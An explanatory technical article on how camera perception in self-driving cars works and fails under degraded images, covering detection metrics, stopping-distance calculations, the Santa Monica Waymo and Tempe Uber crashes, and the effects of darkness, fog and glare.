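# Camera perception in self-driving cars when image quality degrades

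## What a self-driving car must see and what counts as a failure

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes according to what its sensors detect. Its perception system, made up of the sensors and the software that interprets their signals, produces a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds, such as a van 40 metres ahead and slowing, a cyclist on the right and a pedestrian at the kerb. Cameras are among the most common sensors because they cost little and colour images show the detail needed to tell a pedestrian from a post. Darkness, fog, glare, dirt on the lens, blur, noise and heavy compression all degrade the image, meaning that it loses information. The neural networks that search images for people tend to find fewer of them in degraded images.

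Camera failures put people outside vehicles at the greatest risk. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites World Health Organization figures of over 1.19 million road deaths a year, more than half of them among pedestrians, cyclists and others not enclosed in a vehicle. Few of the cars involved drive themselves. Private fleets of driverless taxis in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025 but totalled only 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Camera failures have different consequences in cars with driver assistance, which steer and brake while a human must supervise.

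### From light to a braking decision

Light passes through the lens onto the image sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells that convert it into electrical signals. A converter turns the signals into numbers. *ILLRAW* (2026), a paper on object detection, calls the result the RAW image and describes the camera's last component, the image signal processor, which turns the RAW image into a picture for human eyes. The RAW image has one number per cell but contains signals for all three primary colours, as *Spatial-Frequency Aware for Object Detection in RAW Image* (2025) explains. Typically, each cell sits behind a red, green or blue filter, and the processor estimates the two missing colours from the neighbouring cells, a step known as demosaicing.

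The processor also balances the colours, compresses the range of brightness, suppresses noise and sharpens edges. Its output has 8 bits per colour, or 256 levels, many fewer than the sensor delivered. According to *FreqAdapt* (2026), demosaicing can blur fine patterns, compressing the brightness range loses detail in shadows and highlights, and aggressive sharpening amplifies noise. A person in a dark coat who differs from the shadow behind them by a few levels in the RAW data may be indistinguishable from it in the finished picture. Some researchers therefore feed RAW data straight to the detector. Others keep the processor and tune its settings for computer vision, an approach that *Near-field Perception for Low-Speed Vehicle Automation using Surround-view Fisheye Cameras* (2021) mentions.

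Next comes the detector, a neural network that searches the picture for objects. For each candidate it returns a rectangle (the bounding box), a label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The amount of data collapses at this point. A colour frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels holds about 6.2 million numbers, while twenty boxes with a label, a score and four coordinates each come to 120. In a system built from separate stages, the later ones work from those 120 numbers and cannot recover a person whom the detector left out. (Some newer designs run one network from the image to the planned path, with no explicit list in between. A person can still drop out of the calculation, but it is harder to say where.)

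A single bounding box shows where an object is in one image but not how fast it is moving. The tracker links an object's boxes across successive frames, estimates its velocity, and can keep following it if the detector misses it for a frame or two. Prediction software then estimates the object's future path, and Zhang and colleagues add a stage that infers intent, such as whether a pedestrian at the kerb means to cross. The planner compares the predicted paths with the car's own path and decides whether to brake.

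The scene keeps changing while the car processes what it sees. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (2026) describes a production car computer that repeats the chain from camera shutter to finished plan every 100 milliseconds. Extra sensors can add delay because they run at different rates. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey, gives 30 to 60 frames a second for cameras and 10 to 20 for lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so the software has to buffer and align the streams before combining them. The survey therefore recommends timing the whole chain, not just the neural network. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) reports a top speed of 80 metres a second. At that speed, a car travels eight metres in a tenth of a second, and the paper's tracker explicitly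 corrects for the delay.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

The detector produces many weak candidates, and the software passes on those that score above a confidence threshold and drops the rest. This filtering can result in a miss (false negative), where the system does not report a real person or object, or a false alarm (false positive), where it reports an object that is not there.

Suppose a street scene contains ten pedestrians and the detector produces twelve candidate boxes. The table lists the boxes in order of score. At each row, recall is the share of the ten pedestrians found so far, and precision is the share of boxes so far that contain a pedestrian.

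| Confidence score | What is really there | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | pedestrian | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 0.93 | pedestrian | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | pedestrian | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| 0.84 | pedestrian | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| 0.78 | street sign | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| 0.72 | pedestrian | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.61 | pedestrian | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| 0.52 | shadow | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.47 | pedestrian | 0.7 | 0.78 |
| 0.41 | litter bin | 0.7 | 0.70 |
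| 0.36 | reflection | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| 0.31 | pedestrian | 0.8 | 0.67 |

With the threshold at 0.7, the system reports six boxes, five around pedestrians and one around a street sign, and misses the other five pedestrians. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 reduces the misses to two but raises the false alarms from one to four. No threshold finds everyone in this scene, because the system never produced a box for two of the ten pedestrians.

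Scoring a detector also requires a rule for whether a box "contains" a pedestrian. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the detector's box shares with the true box, divided by the total area they cover together. If the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, a detector's box of the same size placed 10 pixels too far to the right shares 3,000 pixels with it out of 5,000, which gives an IoU of 0.6. At 20 pixels off, the IoU drops to 0.33. Under the common requirement of at least 0.5, the first box is a hit, while the second counts as a false alarm and its pedestrian as a miss, although a car might well have braked for either.

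Researchers often summarize a table like this with one number, average precision. The simplest version takes the precision at each row where the detector finds a new pedestrian, counts zero for each pedestrian it never finds, and averages over all ten. Here that gives 0.71. (Benchmarks smooth the values in slightly different ways, and "mean average precision" averages again over object classes.) Average precision is useful for ranking detectors but is a rather poor measure of safety, because it combines all thresholds, whereas a car usually runs at one, and it gives a person on the far pavement the same weight as a person directly in front of the car.

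Good precision guarantees little about recall, and vice versa. In *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) trained two detectors at the German Aerospace Center to find pedestrians in American road images, and required an IoU of 0.5. With a fixed threshold, YOLOv11 reached a precision of 0.996 and a recall of 0.428, averaged over the frames. Almost everything it reported was a pedestrian, but on average it found fewer than half of the pedestrians in a frame. The other detector, DETR, had a higher recall of 0.605, but its precision was only 0.366. The researchers trained both detectors without the artificially altered images that are normally used, so neither result represents a production car.

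Recall per frame also doesn't measure the chance of hitting someone, because a detector usually has many frames in which to find each person. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes ten frames in a third of a second. If a detector had a 50% chance of missing a person in each frame, and the misses were independent, it would miss that person ten times in a row in about one case in a thousand. But the misses are not independent. Conditions such as a dark coat or thick fog persist from one frame to the next, so a person missed once is likely to be missed again.

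### Why a miss is silent

When the system reports a pedestrian, the software can compare the position with a second sensor's reading or wait for the next frame. An unreported pedestrian prompts no such check because there is no position to look at. The two people without a box, for example, have no row in the table either. Kees and colleagues give this as one reason for treating misses as the worse error. A second sensor can expose a miss only if it covers the whole scene independently, rather than just confirming the camera's reports.

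Their other reason is that a miss can end with the front of the car hitting an unprotected person, whereas a false alarm can make the car brake needlessly and be hit from behind, where bodywork protects the occupants. They acknowledge that this comparison is simplified, and needless braking could injure a motorcyclist following behind. The comparison also applies only above a certain level of automation. Where a human driver supervises, Kees and colleagues treat misses as negligible for the safety analysis because the driver must be able to brake.

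### Who has to notice what the camera missed

The engineering body SAE International defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5 in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed. At Level 2 it controls both, but the driver still supervises and responds to the road. From Level 3 upwards an automated driving system performs the entire driving task, though at Level 3 a human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system, such as a driverless taxi's, does not need a human to take over within its operating limits, and a Level 5 system has no such limits. Automatic emergency braking is not part of the scale, and a car at any level may have it.

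Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* stresses that the levels describe features rather than vehicles, since a feature may be switched off or unavailable. The same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 on the next street. Each feature also has an operational design domain, which is the range of roads, speeds, weather and light its makers designed it for. A driverless taxi might work only in one city, below a set speed and outside heavy fog. Narrowing the domain is one of the few sure ways to avoid misses, provided the car can detect when it has reached the domain's limits.

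The levels of driving automation define who is responsible for driving, but they don't predict whether that person will pay attention. Under iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Missed detections therefore still matter at Level 2, because the driver responsible for braking may not be watching when the system misses a pedestrian.

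### When nothing is broken

Engineers call it a fault when a component no longer does what its specification requires, for example because a camera cable snaps or a processor crashes. But a detector can miss a child in fog even when the lens is clean, every circuit passes its self-test and the software runs as written. This is a functional insufficiency, meaning that the system as designed cannot cope with the scene. The software vendor itemis gives the example of a camera that fails to detect an obstacle in low sun.

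ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers insufficiencies. These include shortcomings in performance, like the one in fog, and shortcomings in the specification itself. A requirement that describes pedestrians as upright figures and leaves out a child lying on a sledge would be a shortcoming in the specification. Research papers use terms more loosely. Kees and colleagues, for example, call a dark or dirty image a fault even when every part of the camera works.

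A spare part helps against a fault but may not help against an insufficiency, because a second camera of the same kind, running the same software in the same fog, may well miss the same child. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event makes several supposedly independent channels fail at once.

### Two meanings of zero fault tolerance

*Concepts and Requirements*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), defines hardware fault tolerance as the number of failures a subsystem can suffer and still work. Zero fault tolerance therefore means that a single fault is enough to lose the function, not that no failure is acceptable, as the phrase implies in everyday speech. A car with one forward camera and nothing else to detect pedestrians has zero fault tolerance, so a loose plug can leave it unable to detect them. With three cameras, of which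 any two suffice, the tolerance is one. In general, a group that needs *k* working channels out of *n* tolerates *n* − *k* failures. This number counts only failed channels, so it doesn't account for fog.

Even the strictest engineering targets allow some failures. For a safety function that runs continuously, the top level in the industrial standard behind the NTNU text allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours on average. The car standard ISO 21448 seeks the absence of unreasonable risk, and its contents list includes a clause on acceptance criteria for the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the safety work. The first global rules for automated driving systems, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, require manufacturers to show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, according to UN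 News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). These rules do not cover driver assistance.

Even people who understand statistics still speak of zero failures when the pedestrian is a child. A child gained nothing from the decision to put the car on the road and cannot be relied on to follow traffic rules, so the whole duty of care falls on the driver or the maker of the self-driving system. Parents also think about a single crossing rather than a failure rate for a fleet over millions of kilometres. Few engineers would want to write down a permitted number of missed children, even when their target implies one.

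A detector can meet a literal demand for zero misses by always reporting a pedestrian. Kees and colleagues describe a detector that grows more cautious as the image gets worse. When the image is completely corrupted, it always reports a pedestrian in front of the car, so the car never sets off. They connect this with the known paradox that the safest automated vehicle is one that does not drive.

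A narrower requirement is easier to test: within its operational design domain, the car must detect every child in its path, or about to enter it, early enough to avoid a collision. A missed frame, or a false alarm that causes brief, gentle braking, can be acceptable under this requirement, but a detection that comes too late is a failure. The deadline for detection depends on the car's speed, its distance from the child and the delay between image capture and braking.

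## How much time there is to detect a child in the road

A car cannot stop the moment a child appears. It keeps its full speed while the system captures an image, interprets it and applies the brakes, and only then does it slow down. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay and *a* the deceleration, the stopping distance is

*d* = *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

The table assumes a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

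| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph (7.6 m/s) | 3.8 m | 4.1 m | 7.9 m |
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 6.7 m | 12.8 m | 19.5 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so the faster car needs about two and a half times as much road to stop, although its speed is less than double. If a child steps out at a distance *D* that is too short for the car to stop, the impact speed *u* is given by *u*² = *v*² − 2*a*(*D* − *v*·*t*). If *D* is 10 metres, the car at 17 mph stops with two metres to spare, while the car at 30 mph travels 6.7 metres before the brakes engage and hits the child at about 26 mph.

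Rain degrades the camera image and lengthens the braking distance. If a wet road reduces the deceleration to 5 m/s², the car at 30 mph needs nearly 25 metres to stop, plus any distance it travels before the detector recognises the child.

### Where half a second goes

The half-second is an assumption, and so is the way the next table divides it into stages. The actual times vary from car to car, but every car has to go through all of them.

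| Stage | Assumed time | Distance at 17 mph | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next frame, exposing it and reading it out | 0.05 s | 0.4 m | 0.7 m |
| Processing the image and planning a response | 0.10 s | 0.8 m | 1.3 m |
| Confirming the track over three more frames | 0.10 s | 0.8 m | 1.3 m |
| Brake build-up | 0.25 s | 1.9 m | 3.4 m |
| Total | 0.50 s | 3.8 m | 6.7 m |

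If a camera records 30 frames a second and a child steps into the road just after one exposure, up to 33 milliseconds may pass before the next. The exposure itself takes a few milliseconds in daylight and longer in the dark. Processing takes 100 milliseconds, the same as the cycle of the production computer described in the previous section.

Confirmation takes time because the tracker needs several positions to estimate an object's speed, and because a box that appears in only one frame is fairly likely to be a false alarm. Skipping confirmation saves 0.1 seconds, but the car will then brake more often for shadows and litter bins.

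After the planner decides to brake, the brake system still has to build up pressure and press the pads against the discs. The car slows a little during this build-up, so the 0.25 seconds is the equivalent delay with the car still at full speed.

Detection always takes some time, because the sensor must collect light before there is an image to search. A child coming out from behind a car also appears bit by bit, perhaps a shoe and a sleeve first, so the detector may need another frame or two before enough of her is visible to recognise. Even if engineers could eliminate every delay, a car at 17 mph could not brake in time for a child who appears three metres ahead.

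### Misses that repeat from frame to frame

A detector's misses tend to persist from one frame to the next, which makes it more likely to miss a child in several frames in a row. Suppose a detector finds a visible child in 90% of frames. Over five frames, or a sixth of a second, the chance of missing her in every frame is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, if the misses are independent. If they are fully correlated, all five frames have the same result, and the chance is one in ten. A test that measures only the percentage of frames with a detection gives 90% in both cases, so it cannot show which detector is safer.

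Real misses fall somewhere in between, but a small amount of persistence causes most of the failures to detect a child. Suppose the detector cannot find the child in any frame in 1% of encounters, for example because dirt covers that part of the lens, and its misses are independent in the other 99%. To keep the average recall at 90%, it must miss about 9% of frames in those other encounters. It then misses five frames in a row there about six times in a million. But it still misses the child in the 1%, so overall it misses about one child in a hundred, a thousand times as many as the calculation with independent frames predicts.

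More frames help only where something changes between them. Sensor noise differs in every frame, and a passing reflection may be gone in the next. Fog scatters light all along the path to the child. Both fog and a smear on the lens last far longer than the sixth of a second that five frames take. The view changes a little as the car gets closer and the child looks larger, but at 17 mph the car moves only 1.3 metres in five frames. Waiting for a better view also leaves the car less distance in which to stop.

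Low recall can delay detection considerably even when the misses are independent. With 90% recall, a strict tracker that requires four detections in a row, as in the table above, waits 5.2 frames on average, or 0.17 seconds. With 50% recall, the average wait is 30 frames, or one second, and a car at 17 mph travels about six metres further before it starts to brake than it would with 90% recall. For this reason, practical trackers usually tolerate one or two missed detections, although this produces more false alarms. A degraded image can therefore cause a collision if it delays detection for long enough, even if it never hides the child completely.

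### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Level 4 self-driving Waymo taxi with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, released preliminary findings on 3 March.

According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo car had dropped off a passenger outside the school, turned left and was heading north at 17 mph, in daylight on a dry road. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth through its right rear door, on the side facing away from the Waymo car. She moved towards the front of it and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its right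 headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

The vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gave a different account of how she entered the road. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened its investigation on 28 January, describes the child running out from behind a double-parked SUV, while in NTSB's account the SUV was standing in the queue. NTSB had video from a school surveillance camera and from the car itself, so its version is probably more accurate, although still preliminary. Waymo's crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), also describes vehicles stopped in the opposing lane.

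This discrepancy affects how predictable the danger was. A double-parked SUV is an unusual obstacle that would make many drivers slow down. A queue at a stop sign is common, so a driver would have to consider the school and the time of day to expect a child to step out of it. But the other children, crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles that NHTSA noted nearby were also clues.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that its system detected the child "immediately" as she began to emerge, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. NTSB gave the same approach speed but no impact speed or detection time, so Waymo is the only public source for those two details.

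Waymo's post does not include the distance at which the child came into view, but the stopping formula gives a rough estimate. Braking from 17 to 6 mph at 7 m/s² takes 3.6 metres. Adding 3.8 metres for a half-second delay before braking puts the child about 7.4 metres ahead when she first became visible, roughly 1.2 seconds before the collision. The car would have needed 7.9 metres to stop, half a metre more than it had. The next table shows the speed at impact for different delays over the same 7.4 metres.

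| Delay before full braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 0.4 s | none (the car stops in time) |
| 0.5 s | 6 mph |
| 0.6 s | 9 mph |
| 0.7 s | 12 mph |
| 0.8 s | 14 mph |
| 0.9 s | 16 mph |

Each extra tenth of a second of delay in detecting the child adds two or three mph to the impact speed. The weather was clear that morning, but if fog or a dirty lens had caused the system to lose the first three or four frames, the car would have hit the girl at about 9 mph instead of 6.

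### The modelled human driver

Waymo also estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have struck the girl at about 14 mph. The figure comes from Waymo's own model, which the company calls "our peer-reviewed model". In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, that phrase links to a 2022 Waymo post about benchmarking.

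The result is not obviously unfair to human drivers. In the table above, 14 mph corresponds to a delay of 0.8 seconds, which is quick for a person who has to notice a child, move a foot and press the pedal. With a one-second delay, a driver would not have started to slow down before the collision. But peer review of a model does not verify the inputs for a particular crash, and Waymo's post does not list them. Verifying them would require an independent reconstruction from the car's logs.

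A larger problem is that the comparison starts from the "same situation", which presumably includes the same approach speed, so it can't show whether a careful person would have been driving at 17 mph past a line of stopped cars outside a school. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies automated vehicles, told KQED that many people exceed the limit in school zones and that a faster car would have caused a much more severe collision. He is probably right about typical drivers, but Waymo's comparison uses a fully attentive driver, who might have gone slower than 17 mph.

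### Detection, occlusion or speed

By the estimates above, the car was only half a metre short of the distance it needed to stop, so it could have avoided hitting the girl by detecting her half a metre earlier, braking 0.07 seconds sooner or approaching at 16 mph. She had also crossed almost the full width of the car when its far headlight struck her, so she might have got clear if it had arrived slightly later.

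If Waymo's account is correct, the system detected the child about as soon as the child became visible, so detection was not the main problem. Most of the remaining delay came from steps that no car can skip. A faster computer or quicker brakes might have gained the missing 0.07 seconds, but that might not be enough if another child stepped out a metre closer.

The Suburban hid the girl until she was very near, and better image quality would not have let a camera see through it. But the car could detect that its view was blocked, and it had the whole length of the queue to slow down in response.

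With the same reaction delay and deceleration, a car travelling at 15 mph instead of 17 would have stopped before reaching a child who appeared at the same distance, whatever values are assumed for the two. Braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds, which is 17² − 6² = 253 for slowing from 17 to 6 mph and 15² = 225 for stopping from 15 mph. The slower car also covers less ground during the delay. This comparison is simplified, since a slower car would have been further back when the child ran out, but that would probably have helped her too.

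Fox 11's *Waymo vehicle hits child in Santa Monica* reported that the city requires drivers to stay at or below 15 mph in school zones when children are present, and quoted a conference organiser who questioned the car's speed of 17 mph. NTSB placed the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of the 15 mph zone, so the car was within the posted limit when it hit her. By the estimate above, it had left the slower zone only about five metres before she appeared. Ordinary acceleration could have taken it from 15 to 17 mph in that distance, so the published figures do not show whether it exceeded 15 mph in the slower zone.

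A car within the speed limit can still be going too fast to stop for a child it cannot yet see. NHTSA is examining whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, and is also asking how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones. The car's speed before the girl appeared seems the most useful thing to examine, because it was the one factor the car controlled at that point. Slowing down has limits, however, since a car with the same delay and brakes would have to pass every such queue at less than 9 mph to stop for a child who steps out three metres ahead.

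The crash report copied by Platform Aeronaut lists the car as operating within its design domain. The previous section ended with the requirement to detect every child early enough to avoid a collision. The crash counts as a failure under that requirement even if the detector missed nothing.

Neither agency appears to have reached a conclusion. NTSB was still investigating all aspects of the crash when it released its preliminary findings in March. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 9 November 2026) mentioned NHTSA's January investigation but reported no outcome.

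### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with an automated driving system still in development and a human operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The system had several seconds to react but did not use them effectively.

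The NTSB found in its final report that radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 350 feet (107 metres) away and travelling at 44 mph. With the delay and braking assumed earlier, stopping from that speed takes about 38 metres, so the car could have continued at that speed for about 3.5 seconds after the first detection and still stopped in time.

The system's log shows how it spent those seconds.

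| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | no path predicted |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
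| 2.5 | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the SUV's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's path; the system recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | bicycle | the system sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected her throughout, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not calculate that she was walking steadily across the road. It assumed that unknown objects stood still, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would usually follow the lane. Because of these assumptions, it did not predict that she would enter the SUV's path until she was almost in front of it.

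A stable "pedestrian" label might have helped, because the software could predict a crossing from the observed speed of someone it continuously recognised as a pedestrian. But it did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. NTSB considered such crossings a foreseeable risk, since Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators reported occasionally meeting pedestrians who crossed this way. The system recorded no sensor failure on the trip. The problem was a functional insufficiency, as described in the previous section, in the classification and prediction that followed detection.

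The system then lost another second because Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision seemed to require a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in deceleration. Uber was worried that false alarms would trigger violent manoeuvres, and it intended the pause to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, it was designed to use maximum braking only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

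The SUV was about 22 metres from the woman when the pause began, judging by the speeds in the log. To stop in that distance, it would have had to brake at about 8.4 m/s² straight away. This exceeded Uber's limit, but not the roughly 9 m/s² that Tempe police calculated the SUV could achieve on that road. Braking at 7 m/s² after a quarter-second of brake build-up would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 25 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could increase, so the system would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the SUV would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

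The human operator, who was the backup, also reacted too late. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before the impact until about one second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman and braked only afterwards. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when the object was reclassified, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not prevent a collision.

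The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 mph. Like Waymo's comparison, this was a manufacturer's model of its own product, and it assumed ideal sensors. But NTSB also cited a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, in which a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

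Cameras alone would have given much less warning. In the recording from the system's forward camera, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. To stop from 44 mph, the system needed to detect her at least 1.9 seconds before impact, so a detector relying on that recording would have had about a tenth of a second to spare. However, the recording may not match what the detector received. The road had working street lights, and investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably farther than the SUV's dashboard video suggested.

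## How darkness, weather, glare and dirt degrade a camera image

A detector can find a child only if she covers enough pixels and differs enough from the background. Distance reduces the number of pixels even in perfect conditions. In a camera with a focal length of *f* pixels, an object of height *H* at distance *d* appears *f*·*H*/*d* pixels tall. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a child 1.2 metres tall is 90 pixels high at 20 metres and 30 pixels high at 60 metres. Her width shrinks in the same proportion, so at 60 metres she covers a ninth as many pixels as at 20 metres.

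A longer lens makes the child larger in the image but narrows the view. Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon (2025), in *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection*, model a camera behind the windscreen of a Cadillac Escalade. The camera's focal length works out at about 4,600 pixels, so the child would appear 93 pixels tall at 60 metres. But at 20 metres the camera covers a strip less than nine metres wide, so a child on the pavement might be outside the picture. The 1,500-pixel camera covers nearly 26 metres at that distance if its image is 1,920 pixels wide.

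### Darkness

Light arrives as photons at random moments, so if a pixel collects *N* photons on average, the count varies by about √*N* from one exposure to the next. This variation is called shot noise, and it gives a signal-to-noise ratio of *N*/√*N* = √*N*. The ratio is 100 for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons and 10 for one that collects 100. A better sensor can catch more of the photons, but it cannot remove shot noise, because the variation is in the light itself.

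To find the child, the detector needs a difference between her and the background. Suppose each background pixel receives 20% more light than each pixel of her coat. In good light, the counts might be 12,000 and 10,000. The difference of 2,000 is about 13 times the combined noise, which is √22,000, or about 148. With a hundredth of the light, the difference is 20 and the noise is about 15, so comparing one pixel with another barely distinguishes her from the background.

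Averaging over many pixels helps because the noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of pixels. At 60 metres, the child covers a ninth as many pixels as at 20 metres, so she stands out from the noise only a third as clearly. If the car's headlights are the main source of light, she also receives roughly a ninth as much light, which reduces the signal-to-noise ratio by another factor of three.

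The camera's electronics also add noise. *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (2020) examines how electrical noise on the sensor's power supply affects row noise, which appears as stripes across the image. In low light, this kind of noise can dominate the picture. Heat also degrades the image by increasing dark current, a signal that builds up in the sensor without any light. Dark current doubles with about every 10 °C, according to a white paper on automotive imaging from the engineering body IEEE (2018), so a sensor 40 °C hotter would have about 16 times as much.

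Amplifying the signal brightens a dark picture but also amplifies the noise. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared a round aperture with a slit that had 28% of its area and so needed about 3.6 times the gain. Their detectors, trained on synthetic traffic signs and lights, got noticeably worse only at the highest gain tested. However, the researchers had measured the camera's noise with the lens covered, which leaves out shot noise, and a lit traffic light is much easier to see at night than a dark coat.

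A longer exposure collects more photons, but the child moves while the shutter is open. If she runs across the view at 3 m/s, she travels 6 centimetres in 20 milliseconds. At a distance of 20 metres, that smears her outline over 1,500 × 0.06 / 20 = 4.5 pixels. The table shows the trade-off for a pixel that collects 100 photons in 20 milliseconds.

| Exposure | Photons | Signal-to-noise ratio | Blur |
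|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 25 | 5 | 1.1 pixels |
| 10 ms | 50 | 7 | 2.3 pixels |
| 20 ms | 100 | 10 | 4.5 pixels |
| 30 ms | 150 | 12 | 6.8 pixels |

A child running sideways is perhaps 20 pixels wide at 20 metres, so a blur of 4.5 pixels affects much of her outline, and her legs blur more because they swing faster than her body moves. At 60 metres the blur is only 1.5 pixels, but her image is smaller by the same factor. Blur from the car's rotation does not shrink with distance. If the car turns at 10 degrees a second, the whole image shifts by about five pixels in 20 milliseconds, which is most of the width of a child 60 metres away.

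### Fog, rain and snow

Fog droplets scatter part of the child's light out of its path to the camera and scatter daylight from elsewhere into that path. The standard description of both effects is

*I* = *J*·e^(−*βd*) + *A*(1 − e^(−*βd*))

where *J* is the brightness an object would have in clear air, *I* the brightness the camera records, *A* the brightness of the fog, *d* the distance and *β* the amount of scattering per metre. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, use a scattering model of this type to add artificial fog to driving images, with dense fog corresponding to a visibility of about 100 metres. By a common convention, visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. This makes *β* about 3 divided by the visibility, or 0.03 per metre in dense fog.

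Suppose a coat has a brightness of 30, a wall just behind it 80 and the fog 200. At 50 metres, e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, so the camera records roughly 162 for the coat and 173 for the wall. The fog adds the same amount to both, and their difference shrinks from 50 to 11, or 22% of its original value. The next table gives the share that remains at other distances.

| Distance | Dense fog (100 m visibility) | Light haze (500 m visibility) |
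|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 94% |
| 20 m | 55% | 89% |
| 50 m | 22% | 74% |
| 60 m | 17% | 70% |
| 100 m | 5% | 55% |

This simple form assumes even daylight. At night, headlights light the fog just in front of the car much more strongly than the fog further away, so *A* is no longer a single number. The formula also leaves out light that scatters several times and blurs outlines. Artificial fog that lacks these effects may be a poor substitute for real fog at night.

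Raindrops and snowflakes in the air are large enough to show up individually. A raindrop falling at 8 m/s leaves an 8-centimetre streak in a 10-millisecond exposure. Two metres from the camera, that streak is 60 pixels long. It is gone by the next frame, so combining several frames can show what it hid. Distant rain and snow merge into a haze that lowers contrast much as fog does.

### Glare and dynamic range

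A pixel can hold only a limited amount of charge. Once it is full, its reading stays at the maximum even if more light arrives. A pale coat against a low sun can therefore come out the same white as the sky. A shorter exposure keeps the bright areas within range but collects few photons from the shadows. Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest levels a camera can record in one picture. Engineers express it in decibels, with 20 for each factor of ten, so 120 decibels is a ratio of a million to one.

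Many car cameras extend their dynamic range by combining long and short exposures. Where the long exposure is saturated, the camera uses the short one, which has collected far fewer photons. Noise therefore jumps at the switch, and according to an IEEE white paper, some brighter areas end up noisier than darker ones. In the paper's example, reducing these jumps cut the range from 144 decibels (about 16 million to one) to 120 decibels (a million to one). A larger range on a data sheet thus does not guarantee that a child will stand out at every brightness within it. Because the camera takes the exposures one after another, moving objects can also have ghostly edges.

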